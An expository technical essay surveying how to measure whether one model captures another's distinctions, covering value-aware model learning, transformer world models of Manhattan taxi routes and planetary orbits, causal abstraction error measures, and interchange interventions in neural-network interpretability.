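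They then changed the task but not the models. One of the irrelevant numbers, a colour, now showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise in the colour had succeeded 97 percent of the time on the old task, but only 82 percent on the new one. A model with noise in a number that was still irrelevant stayed at 97 percent, even though its total error was slightly larger.

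Among seven learned models, neither the total error nor the relevant error reliably ranked the planners. One learned model was trained on few examples of the agent picking up a key and did not learn to predict the result. Its average error was small because pickups are rare, but the planner using it never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues also had to know in advance which numbers were relevant, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed.

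### Training a model on values

If prediction error is the wrong target, one could train the model on values directly. The usual method samples a next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and the value of the actual next state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go wrong when the model is stochastic.

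For example, suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the average is 5. A perfect model predicts the same distribution, but its samples are independent of what really happens. They disagree with the real outcome half the time, so the average squared difference is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 has an average squared difference of 26, so training selects it even though its value is wrong. The proposed correction subtracts the variance of the model's own samples. The perfect model then scores 50 − 25 = 25, which beats the other model's 26.

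In tests on small random problems, the correction gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. When Voelcker and colleagues trained simulated humanoids in the style of MuZero, the correction also improved control, but it made less difference for simulated dogs.

They also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a model with no randomness can give the right one-step values in a random world. In the example above, it could predict a state worth 5 every time. That is fine for someone who cares only about the average, but the model doesn't represent the possibility of getting 0, which may be what a cautious person most wants to know.

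### One reward or many

The main objection to all these methods is that a model fitted to one reward may drop information that matters for another reward. Examples are the corridor model that merges left with right and the model with noise in the colour. People's goals change, and nobody can list all of them in advance. A model trained to predict everything might do worse on the current task but keep more of the distinctions that matter for later ones.

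How serious this is depends on how many rewards the model has to work for. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows when an agent's values for a set of goals determine a unique model of its environment. If the environment is finite and deterministic, a single goal is enough, provided no two states have the same value. The right end of the corridor meets this condition, but the middle does not. In a random environment with finitely many states, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

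In practice, fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a four-room maze from an agent's values for one goal when movement was deterministic, four when there was wind, and twenty when the agent sometimes teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. The model they recovered from its values was accurate enough to plan how to reach particular speeds, though the agent had never been rewarded for reaching them. So an agent's values for a few goals can contain much more information about its environment than those goals seem to require.

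Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, trained a value predictor on 32 rewards and tested whether it could pick the best action for 16 new ones. It was right 99 percent of the time for a cart and pole, 85 percent for a robot arm and 61 percent for a running robot. For a walking robot it was right 27 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent, but every other method also did badly there. An ordinary world model was right at most 30 percent of the time on each of the four, because most of the variation it had to predict had nothing to do with the agent's actions.

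The results were good because every reward was a weighted sum of at most 24 physical measurements of the robot, so 32 random rewards were enough to cover all the possible sums. The results may not hold for a reward of a different kind. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends declaring the policies, value functions and outcomes for which a model is supposed to be accurate. But the declaration has to cover the distinctions that matter. In the corridor with identical ends, any reward that depends only on what the agent sees gives mirror-image squares the same value, so a model can be accurate for all such rewards without distinguishing the right end from the left.

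## A generative model's map of Manhattan

De Blanc could compare two corridors because each model came with a list of its states, but a language model has no such list. It takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. We have to find out which states it distinguishes by comparing its predictions after different sequences.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by a compass direction for each step of the route. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

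The researchers used three training sets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added random traffic delays. The third had 91 million random walks, in which the taxi turned at random.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. The direction they rated most likely was legal almost 100 percent of the time. Given a new origin and destination, they produced a valid route in 96 to 99 percent of cases, and the model trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest one.

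Vafa and colleagues then drew a map from the model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route didn't fit the real streets. They ran it on 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, between intersections picked at random. About a fifth of these routes were invalid. The map had many streets that don't exist, including some labelled "northwest" that headed east and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they put random mistakes into the same proportion of a set of correct routes, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one. So the model's errors don't look like random mistakes added to routes from a correct map.

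### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

Suppose a one-way street runs east through intersections 1, 2 and 3, and a toll road leads from each of them back to 1. E stands for a step east and T for taking the toll road. Every route starts at 1, and E is illegal at 3. The histories E and ETE both lead to intersection 2.

Someone who had never seen the street could work out its three states from a list of legal routes. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. E and ETE are equivalent. The empty history and E are not, because the taxi can go east twice after the empty history but only once after E. After EE it can't go east at all. Every history falls into one of these three groups, and each group corresponds to an intersection.

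The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, guarantees that this works whenever a machine with finitely many states can generate the sequences. The smallest such machine has exactly one state for each group, so two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. No machine can have fewer states, because histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. The groups themselves can serve as states, because equivalent histories remain equivalent when we add the same legal move to both.

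The street map and the transformer therefore each partition the same set of histories, and we can compare the partitions without a translation map. But the theorem doesn't account for differences between histories that don't affect which moves are legal. E and ETE lead to the same state, even though the passenger on the second route has paid a toll. A model could match the true partition perfectly and still not represent things that matter to the passenger, such as the toll.

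The theorem also explains why checking the next move is a weak test. Intersections 1 and 2 allow the same next moves, so only a longer continuation distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-move predictions after every history has the whole map, but a model with nearly perfect predictions may have almost none of it. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random, regardless of earlier moves, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

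### Splitting and merging

The compression score tests whether a model treats histories alike when they lead to the same state, which here means the same current intersection and destination. Vafa and colleagues took two such histories, sampled 30 continuations from the model after one, and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other, meaning that it gave every turn in the continuation a probability above 1 percent. If the model rejected any of the continuations, the pair scored 0.

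The distinction score compares two histories that lead to different states. It uses the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, such as EE for intersections 1 and 2. Recall is the proportion of these that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Of the continuations that separate the two histories according to the model, precision is the proportion that separate the actual states.

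Compression errors are splits, and failures of distinction recall are mostly merges. For example, a model that accepts EE after ETE but not after E has split intersection 2, while one that accepts EE after both the empty history and E has merged intersections 1 and 2. Two partitions can disagree about a pair of histories only in these two ways, as with the pairs of mushrooms that A and B wrongly split or merged.

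Refinement only requires that a model not wrongly merge states, so the relevant measure is the distinction score. But splits are a problem here, unlike A's harmless extra distinction between mushrooms 1 and 3. If the model accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after another that leads to the same place, it must be wrong about the streets in one of those cases. A model that remembered the taxi's route but made the same predictions regardless would get a perfect compression score.

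| Training set | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost never merges two states, but it splits half of them. The other two models do badly on both measures. The random-walk model had the most training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic model had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model and a much larger network, yet did no better. The test histories were also random walks, which gave the random-walk model an advantage.

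The compression scores depend heavily on the 1 percent threshold. For the random-walk model, a threshold of 10 percent lowers the score to 0.16, and a threshold of one in 10,000 raises it to 0.79 with hardly any loss of distinction. At one in a million, the score reaches 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11. None of the thresholds tested made the model perfect on both compression and distinction. A compression score of 0.50 doesn't mean the model has half the map right, because the test is very strict. If the sampled continuations were 30 turns long, each pair would involve 900 turns, and one independent mismatch in every 1,300 turns would be enough to halve the score. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test based on adversarial sequences that needs no such threshold.

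Vafa and colleagues also tested two transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games scored well, with 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, though the usual tests had shown little difference between the two. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles in a set but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall.

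### What the mismatch costs

A model that picks its own route can avoid the parts of the map it has wrong, so Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, as if the driver had met a closed road. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Training set | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
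|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes have about 38 turns on average, so if 1 percent of turns are detours, roughly a third of routes contain at least one. The proportion of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this model fail. The random-walk model performed well until most of its turns were detours, despite splitting half its states. In this experiment, distinguishing states well seems to have mattered more than compressing them well. But the first two models had much less training on roundabout routes, so the scores may not explain the whole difference.

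### Later models of Manhattan

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks again, this time for six passes through the data, because they found that the original study's single pass was too few. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression, and 85 percent of its routes were valid when 75 percent of turns were detours. Undertraining probably explains some of the weakness found in the original study.

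They also tried to fix what they see as the underlying cause, which is that a transformer can attend to every earlier token and so doesn't need to summarise the history as a current state. Their method, NextLat, adds a second training task in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under the same detours to 95 percent. The reconstructed map still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

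Compression scores were a poor predictor of how well the models handled detours. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead matched NextLat's 95 percent on detours with a compression score of only 0.64. A different multi-token method had a compression score of 0.32, half the ordinary transformer's, but did slightly better than the transformer on detours, at 87 percent.

Training that discourages splitting can also cause wrong merges. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. They trained a small linear model to predict both one and two steps ahead. Because C and D both lead to E, the two-step task also strengthened the connection from A to D, even though the data contained no such step. Their remedy also trains the model's forecasts to match the internal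 states it later reaches along the real route. They report that this makes routes more often legal and the model more robust to perturbations, both in Manhattan and on artificial graphs.

### Orbits without Newton

Another test is whether a model uses its states when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked how the model labelled other histories. If the model has the right states, it should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state (a test for splitting) and often give different labels to histories that lead to different states (a test for merging).

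On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. Its separation score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal next moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The other four kinds of network tested also tended to miss distinctions that made no difference to the next move, which the networks had learned to predict.

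The paper's main experiment concerns planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

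They then trained it further to predict forces, and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) but not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying the true force at two moments in each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the motion. The formula was still wrong, with the force falling off as e⁻ʳ.

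A smaller test used three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, with no indication that the 10 values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the orbit experiment caused the failure. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training histories so that the model would learn to recover from its own small errors. They also varied how many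 past positions the model could see.

Liu and colleagues tested what each model had learned with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activations. A probe could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999 when the model was given only the last two positions, and about 0.9 when it was given 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, the R² was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100. They call the two-position model Newtonian and the 100-position model Keplerian. The Keplerian model made better predictions, so choosing by predictive accuracy would have selected the model from which the force could be recovered less precisely.

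Each description contains every distinction the other makes. The sun has the same mass in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so two successive positions determine the planet's velocity and therefore its whole ellipse. Conversely, the ellipse, the planet's position on it and its direction of travel determine both the force and the velocity. The conditional entropy of each description given the other would therefore be zero. The probes measure how easily a linear formula can extract each quantity, which matters a great deal to someone who must learn the force from only a few examples.

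## Abstraction error between causal models of a room and of lung cancer

Newton's law also predicts how a planet would move if the sun's mass doubled, which a description of its present ellipse does not. People use causal models to answer such what-if questions. A causal model has a list of variables and, for each one, a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule as it was. For example, painting someone's fingers yellow is an intervention on finger colour. It doesn't give them lung cancer, even though yellow fingers are evidence of smoking and so help to predict the disease.

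### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a detailed model of a room has the temperatures of the left and right halves and how warm someone sitting on the left feels. A simple model has only the average temperature and how warm the person feels. The translation map averages the two temperatures and leaves how warm the person feels unchanged.

We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the resulting state into the simple model, or we can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simple model. The simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same state for every allowed intervention and every background condition, meaning the causes outside the model, such as the weather. Only some interventions are allowed because others have no translation. For instance, heating only the left half of the room doesn't determine the average temperature.

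Exact abstraction extends refinement from states to causes and effects. The detailed model refines the simple one because the map is a function. When the two routes also agree, both models describe the same causal relations.

For models that don't match exactly, Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the two routes end:

error = min over matchings · max over interventions and conditions · d(translated detailed result, simple result)

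The user chooses the distance d between states of the simple model. A matching pairs the background conditions of the detailed model with those of the simple one, and the formula uses the best matching because the pairing itself matters little. The error is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

Suppose the simple model of the room predicts that the person feels the average temperature, and the only intervention is to set that average to 20°C. Someone could do this by setting both halves to 20°C, or by setting one to 0°C and the other to 40°C. The simple model is wrong by 20 degrees in the uneven case, so its abstraction error is 20 degrees.

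This seems harsh if the heater has a fan that nearly always spreads the warmth evenly. Beckers and colleagues offer a variant that weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to carry out the simple intervention that way. If the uneven case happens one time in a hundred, the error falls to 0.2 degrees. The variant still takes the worst case over the simple model's interventions. They also suggest measuring the probability that the error exceeds a chosen threshold. Here that probability is 1 percent for any threshold below 20 degrees. The average might be enough for an owner who cares about comfort, but an owner with a water pipe along the left wall would want to know about the 1 percent chance of a large error.

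### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, ask what happens when someone simplifies a model in several steps. In their example, the settings of two air conditioners and the temperature each range from 1 to 100. If both air conditioners are set to 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². If only the first is set to 100, it is proportional to 1/n³. Otherwise it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, so the temperature is almost always 1.

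The first simplification removes the effect of the second air conditioner, and the next also removes the effect of the first air conditioner. Each simplified model averages over the settings it ignores. The three models predict the following when someone sets both air conditioners to 100.

| Model | Chance of a temperature above 1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 39% |
| Without the second unit's effect | 17% |
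| Without either unit's effect | 1.2% |

(The paper prints 0.01 percent for the last figure, but its formulas give about 1.2 percent.)

For this intervention, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.22 for the first step, 0.39 for the second, and 1.52 between the original and the final model. Someone who checked only the separate steps might accept both and expect a total of about 0.61.

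This happens because the divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the model being replaced. The second step makes some warm temperatures about a hundred times less likely. This adds little error when we start from the middle model, which already gives warm temperatures a low probability, but much more when we start from the original. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined error can be as large as we like even when the error of each step is as small as we like.

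Their own error instead uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides which of two models to draw an outcome from, the divergence is the information that the outcome gives about the coin flip. With natural logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to about 0.83.

To compute the full error, we start from an intervention in the simpler model and choose a detailed intervention to carry it out, using probabilities the modeller must state. For example, a doctor can lower total cholesterol through various diets, which affect its two main components differently. We then run the detailed model, translate the result back, and find its distance from the simpler model's prediction. The error is the largest such distance over all interventions. In the air-conditioning example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole has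 an error of 0.37, less than their sum of 0.42.

### Why the errors should add up

Most people build a simple model by simplifying one that somebody else has already checked, not by starting from the most detailed model available. If the errors from successive simplifications couldn't be added together, the earlier check would give no assurance about the new model, and every new version would have to be compared with the most detailed model.

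The proof that Rischel and Weichwald's errors add up compares three ways of predicting the result of an intervention in the simplest model:

1. Use the simplest model itself.
2. Translate the intervention into the middle model, run that, and translate the result back.
3. Translate all the way down to the original, run that, and translate the result all the way back.

The first two predictions differ by at most the error of the second simplification. The second and third use the same translations before and after running a model, and differ only because one runs the middle model and the other runs the original. Passing two sets of probabilities through the same translation can't make them easier to tell apart, so these predictions differ by at most the error of the first simplification. By the triangle inequality, the error of the combined simplification is at most the sum of the two errors.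 Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't give this bound because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

A user-chosen distance can also fail because a translation may enlarge differences. A tenth of a degree is a small difference on a thermometer, but after translation into "frozen" and "not frozen" it can become the largest possible difference. Beckers and colleagues account for this with a factor k, the most that the translation enlarges any relevant difference. If a detailed model is wrong by at most α and has an exact abstraction, the abstraction is wrong by at most kα.

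Additivity also helps bound the gap between models and reality. Rischel and Weichwald imagine playing the coin game with a real experiment in place of one of the models. If a reference model is known to be within some distance of reality, we can bound how far a simplification of it is from reality without repeating the experiment. The bound is that distance plus the abstraction error, provided the simpler model's measurements and interventions are carried over faithfully.

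Errors add along a chain of models, but not along a chain of causes inside one model. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give a counterexample in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, restated here with smoking, tar and cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer both directly and through tar in the lungs, and a simpler model leaves out the direct effect. The simpler model can be exactly right about the effects of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, but wrong about the effect of smoking on cancer. A full check therefore has to cover every pair of sets of variables, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

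### A perfect score for a model with one state

Zennaro and colleagues also give an example with two laboratories. Lab A's model has smoking, tar and lung cancer, while Lab B's has only smoking and a health index with two values. The translation matches smokers with smokers and cancer with the index's second value, which we can call "ill".

| | Cancer in Lab A's model | Ill in Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|
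| Non-smokers | 10% | 60% |
| Smokers | 34% | 80% |

Zennaro and colleagues call the disagreement between the two routes the interventional consistency error. It is 0.385 here and comes from the non-smokers. Lab B's percentages are far too high, but its model still shows that smoking is harmful. A third model has a single state and makes no predictions. Its consistency error is 0 because both routes can only end in that state.

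Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas had already pointed out in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) that searching for the abstraction with the least error can end at the one-state model.

Whether zero error for a one-state model is a fault depends on which model is the reference. If the reference is a person's simple model and the detailed model is a machine's, consistency error runs in the right direction, because it tests whether the machine's states determine the person's and whether the two models agree about causes. A person's one-state model has no distinctions to lose, so the error should be zero. But if the detailed model is the reference and the simple one is meant to replace it, the replacement can have zero error even if it loses every distinction in the detailed model.

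Zennaro and colleagues translate in both directions to detect that loss. Several detailed states may map to one simple state, so the return translation divides that state's probability equally among them. Translating both ways gives four measures, which differ in where the intervention starts and where we compare the results.

| Measure | Intervention starts in | Results compared in |
|---|---|---|
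| Interventional consistency | Detailed model | Simple model |
| Interventional information loss | Detailed model | Detailed model |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Simple model | Simple model |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | Simple model | Detailed model |

Interventional information loss is never smaller than any of the other measures. We compute it by translating an intervention into the simple model, running that model, translating the result back into the detailed model, and comparing it with the detailed model's direct prediction. The third measure can't detect the one-state model's error because it also compares results in the simple model, where every result is the same state.

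Even interventional information loss ranks the one-state model ahead of Lab B's in the laboratory example, the reverse of the expected order. Translating the one-state model's only state back gives everyone a 50 percent chance of cancer. The correct figure for non-smokers is 10 percent, so the loss is about 0.32. Lab B's model gives non-smokers a 60 percent chance, which is further from 10 percent, so its loss is higher, at 0.385. That loss is the same under all four measures because Lab B's translation is one-to-one.

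Part of the error comes from the translation. Suppose we match smokers with Lab B's non-smokers, and cancer with Lab B's "not ill". The translated model gives non-smokers a 20 percent chance of cancer and smokers 40 percent, close to Lab A's figures. The error falls to 0.10 on all four measures. Lab B's model now has a lower information loss than the one-state model, but its consistency error is still higher, because the one-state model's is zero.

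If we swap only the health labels, the error is 0.25, which is lower than with the natural translation. But the translated model now gives non-smokers a 40 percent chance of cancer and smokers a 20 percent chance, so smoking appears to reduce the risk. The error is computed by comparing probabilities one intervention at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the effect of smoking goes in the right direction.

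### Learning the translation

This matters because researchers often look for the translation that minimises the error. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, consider two laboratories that know which of their variables correspond but not which values correspond. There are 5,796 ways to map eight kinds of mushroom onto three categories using every category, and realistic models have too many maps to try one by one. Their method lets the maps take intermediate values and improves them all together by gradient descent. They applied it to experiments on coating battery components from laboratories in France and Britain.

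The 2023 paper on information loss shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Zennaro and colleagues used a standard simulation of lung cancer in which smoking eventually affects coughing and fatigue. They tried every way of turning those two symptoms into a two-valued health index, with three versions of the simple model, to find the best one.

The translation with the least consistency error, 0.029, put people who had both symptoms in the same category as people who had neither. In both models, about 60 percent of non-smokers and 80 percent of smokers fell into this category. But the category mixes the healthiest people with the sickest, so it would be of little use to a doctor.

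Minimising information loss produced a more sensible index, which separated people with both symptoms from everyone else. This index also gave better results when the researchers used it to reconstruct the symptoms and then predict car accidents, which fatigue makes more likely.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate in the detailed model | 68% | 77% |
| Using the most consistent index | 26% | 34% |
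| Using the index with least information loss | 43% | 68% |

The second index was worse at matching frequencies in the simple model, where it was out by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Information loss also counts distinctions that nobody needs, so it doesn't measure value either. In the 2022 paper, a detailed model includes environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and a simple model leaves out the stress. The simple model is exactly right about the effect of smoking on cancer, so its consistency error is 0. But its information loss is 0.44, more than half the maximum, even though a person who only wants to know whether to stop smoking has lost nothing. (That paper measures loss a little differently, by trying to reconstruct the probabilities of all the detailed variables when nobody intervenes.) Zennaro and colleagues propose minimising the consistency error plus a multiple of the information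 loss, and mention that one could weight the loss by the importance of different parts of the system.

### Should the user choose the weights?

Beckers and colleagues leave the distance to the user because people care about different things. With two variables it might be

d = √(w₁·Δ₁² + w₂·Δ₂²)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the errors in the variables and the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much each one matters. A researcher with no interest in height can give it a weight of zero, and errors about height then cost nothing.

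Rischel and Weichwald object to the weights for two reasons. First, the weights apply to the variables of the simple model, so someone comparing candidate models has to judge the importance of "the high-level variables we have just invented". Second, choosing weights takes detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and anyone with that knowledge could test the model on the task directly instead of comparing it with another model. They offer their own measure for people who lack that knowledge and so need a general measure that favours models useful for many tasks.

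The first objection is weaker when the simple model is a person's own. The category "deadly", for example, is already familiar, and most people can judge its importance. The second objection overlooks the common case of someone who knows a good deal about what matters but not which decisions will come up. A patient may be sure that death is worse than a cough without knowing what treatments will be available next year. Weights can express this kind of knowledge in a way that a test on one task can't.

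An unweighted measure has the same problem with rare dangers as missing bits did. If a simple model leaves out an outcome that happens one time in a thousand, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.02, whether the outcome is harmless or fatal. Rischel and Weichwald are right that such a measure suits someone who knows nothing about how the model will be used, but most people know something about that when lives are at stake.

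However, weights apply to differences between states of the simple model, so they can't recover a distinction that the translation has already removed. In the lung cancer simulation, no weight on the health index would separate people with both symptoms from people with neither. To avoid this, the person can check, before measuring anything, that the simple model contains every distinction they care about, or they can put the weights on information loss in the detailed model.

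Users can also express what matters by choosing which interventions to consider. In another simulation, Zennaro and colleagues wanted a detailed model to match a simple model's cancer rates in three environments. When they chose the translation with the smallest worst-case error over all causal interventions, the rates differed by about 25 percentage points on average. When they considered only the most relevant interventions, the difference was about 15 points. As with the families of decisions for the mushrooms, choosing interventions works only if the list includes the ones that turn out to matter.

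### When neither model is an abstraction of the other

Abstraction normally maps a detailed model to a simpler one. Rischel and Weichwald's definition of abstraction error doesn't require the second model to be simpler, so we can also use it to compare two models when neither refines the other. We then need a translation in each direction, and we get an error for each.

The mushroom sortings give a small example. Suppose the only intervention is to put a mushroom of a chosen category in an empty basket, and categories are translated at random, with probabilities set by how often the two models' categories occur together. The person's request for a deadly mushroom becomes a request in model A for one from {7,8}, which is bland half the time. The Jensen–Shannon distance between "certainly deadly" and "deadly half the time" is 0.46, and no other request gives a larger distance, so the error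 is 0.46. In the other direction, a request for {1,2} becomes a request for something tasty, which yields {3,4} half the time, so the error is again 0.46. For model B the error is 0.50 in both directions.

Neither number can be zero when the models cross-cut, as long as the translations are true to the world. A zero would mean that translating a category into the other model and back always returns the same category. By the earlier argument about garblings, this can happen only if one model refines the other.

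A and B nearly tie on this measure because it takes the worst case over requests and doesn't depend on what the categories mean. If the distance counts only whether the mushroom is deadly, and we average it over the random translations, A's error for the person's requests is ½ and B's is 0, which is the ranking someone worried about poison would want.

The guarantee disappears if we choose the translations only to make the errors small. Suppose one model describes an air conditioner that cools the left half of a room, and another describes an identical one that cools the right half. People switch the two on and off independently, so a true translation is a coin toss and the error is 0.46 in each direction. But a translation that pairs "left on" with "right on", and "left cool" with "right cool", has no error in either direction, because the models have the same structure even though they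 describe different things. Someone who relied on this translation to cool the left half would cool the right half instead.

### Abstractions that survive a change of environment

An abstraction can also fail because circumstances change. A model that leaves out air pollution may be right about the effect of smoking in the city where the data was collected but wrong in a city with cleaner air. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) calls the probabilities of the background conditions an environment. An exact abstraction may hold in only one environment. Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter kind that has to hold in all environments, but learning such an abstraction would take data from infinitely many of them.

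Felekis and colleagues take an intermediate approach, considering every environment within a chosen radius of the observed one, where distance reflects how far probability has to move. They choose the translation with the smallest worst-case error across these environments. A radius of zero gives an ordinary abstraction fitted to the data, and increasing it protects against larger changes. They prove how large the radius must be, for a given amount of data, to include the true environment with high probability.

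The researchers tested the method on simulations, battery data and pictures of coloured digits. In linear simulations with no noise added to the test data, ordinary fitting was slightly better, because the robust method gives up some accuracy to prepare for the worst case. The robust method did better than ordinary fitting as the researchers added noise. In a non-linear lung cancer simulation, it did better even without noise.

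When noise was added to all the digit test data, the robust method had an average error of 215, against 22,201 for ordinary fitting and 471 for the best competing method. Picking the radius for its performance on the test lowered the robust method's error to 48. The battery results were much less clear, because the robust method's error was 297 and ordinary fitting's was 320, but both varied by about 150 or more between runs.

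Robustness helps somewhat with rare dangers. A method that allows for deadly mushrooms becoming more common will give more weight to errors about them. But it allows equally for an increase in harmless rare kinds, and it covers only changes within the chosen radius. It also takes the simple model's variables as given, so any distinction they leave out is lost in every environment.

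## A neural network and an algorithm it may implement

In the example of the two air conditioners, a translation chosen only to make the errors small matched the left half of a room with the right half. Researchers who study neural networks constantly risk the same mistake, because they don't know in advance which part of a network corresponds to which part of a human explanation. They take the network as the detailed model and an algorithm that people understand as the simple one, then search for the translation with the best score.

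A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, from which the next layer computes its own. If the activations determine every variable in the algorithm, the network refines the algorithm in the sense used for partitions. But activations can encode a distinction that doesn't affect the output, so researchers also intervene on them to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

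### Swapping part of a network's state

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. The input has four items, which we can write as letters. The correct output is "true" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is "false".

One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two answers. To test whether a network does the same, we run it on two inputs, a base and a source. We then run it on the base again, but replace the part of its activations that we think records the left pair's answer with the same part from the source run, and let the rest of the network continue from there. This is called an interchange intervention, and we can use the algorithm to predict the result.

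| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | yes | no | false |
| Source: D E F F | no | yes | false |
| Base with the source's left answer | no | no | true |

Both inputs give "false" on their own, so a network that outputs "true" after the swap can't simply be copying either answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps, on held-out inputs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is closely related to abstraction error, but averages over swaps instead of taking the worst case. It is also directed, because extra distinctions in the network lower the accuracy only if they affect the output.

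Because the score is an average, errors about rare dangers may barely affect it, as was true of missing bits. Sutter and colleagues avoid rare cases in their task by making each pair match half the time.

### Finding the part to swap

A variable may be spread across several neurons (a neuron is a single position in the list of activations). Suppose L is 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and R does the same for the right pair. If one neuron holds L + R and another holds L − R, swapping either neuron affects both answers. To swap only L, we have to recover L and R from the sum and difference, swap L, and convert back.

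An alignment map is an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, with certain positions assigned to each variable in the algorithm. We apply φ to the activations from two runs of the network, swap the values at one variable's positions, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the results back into activations.

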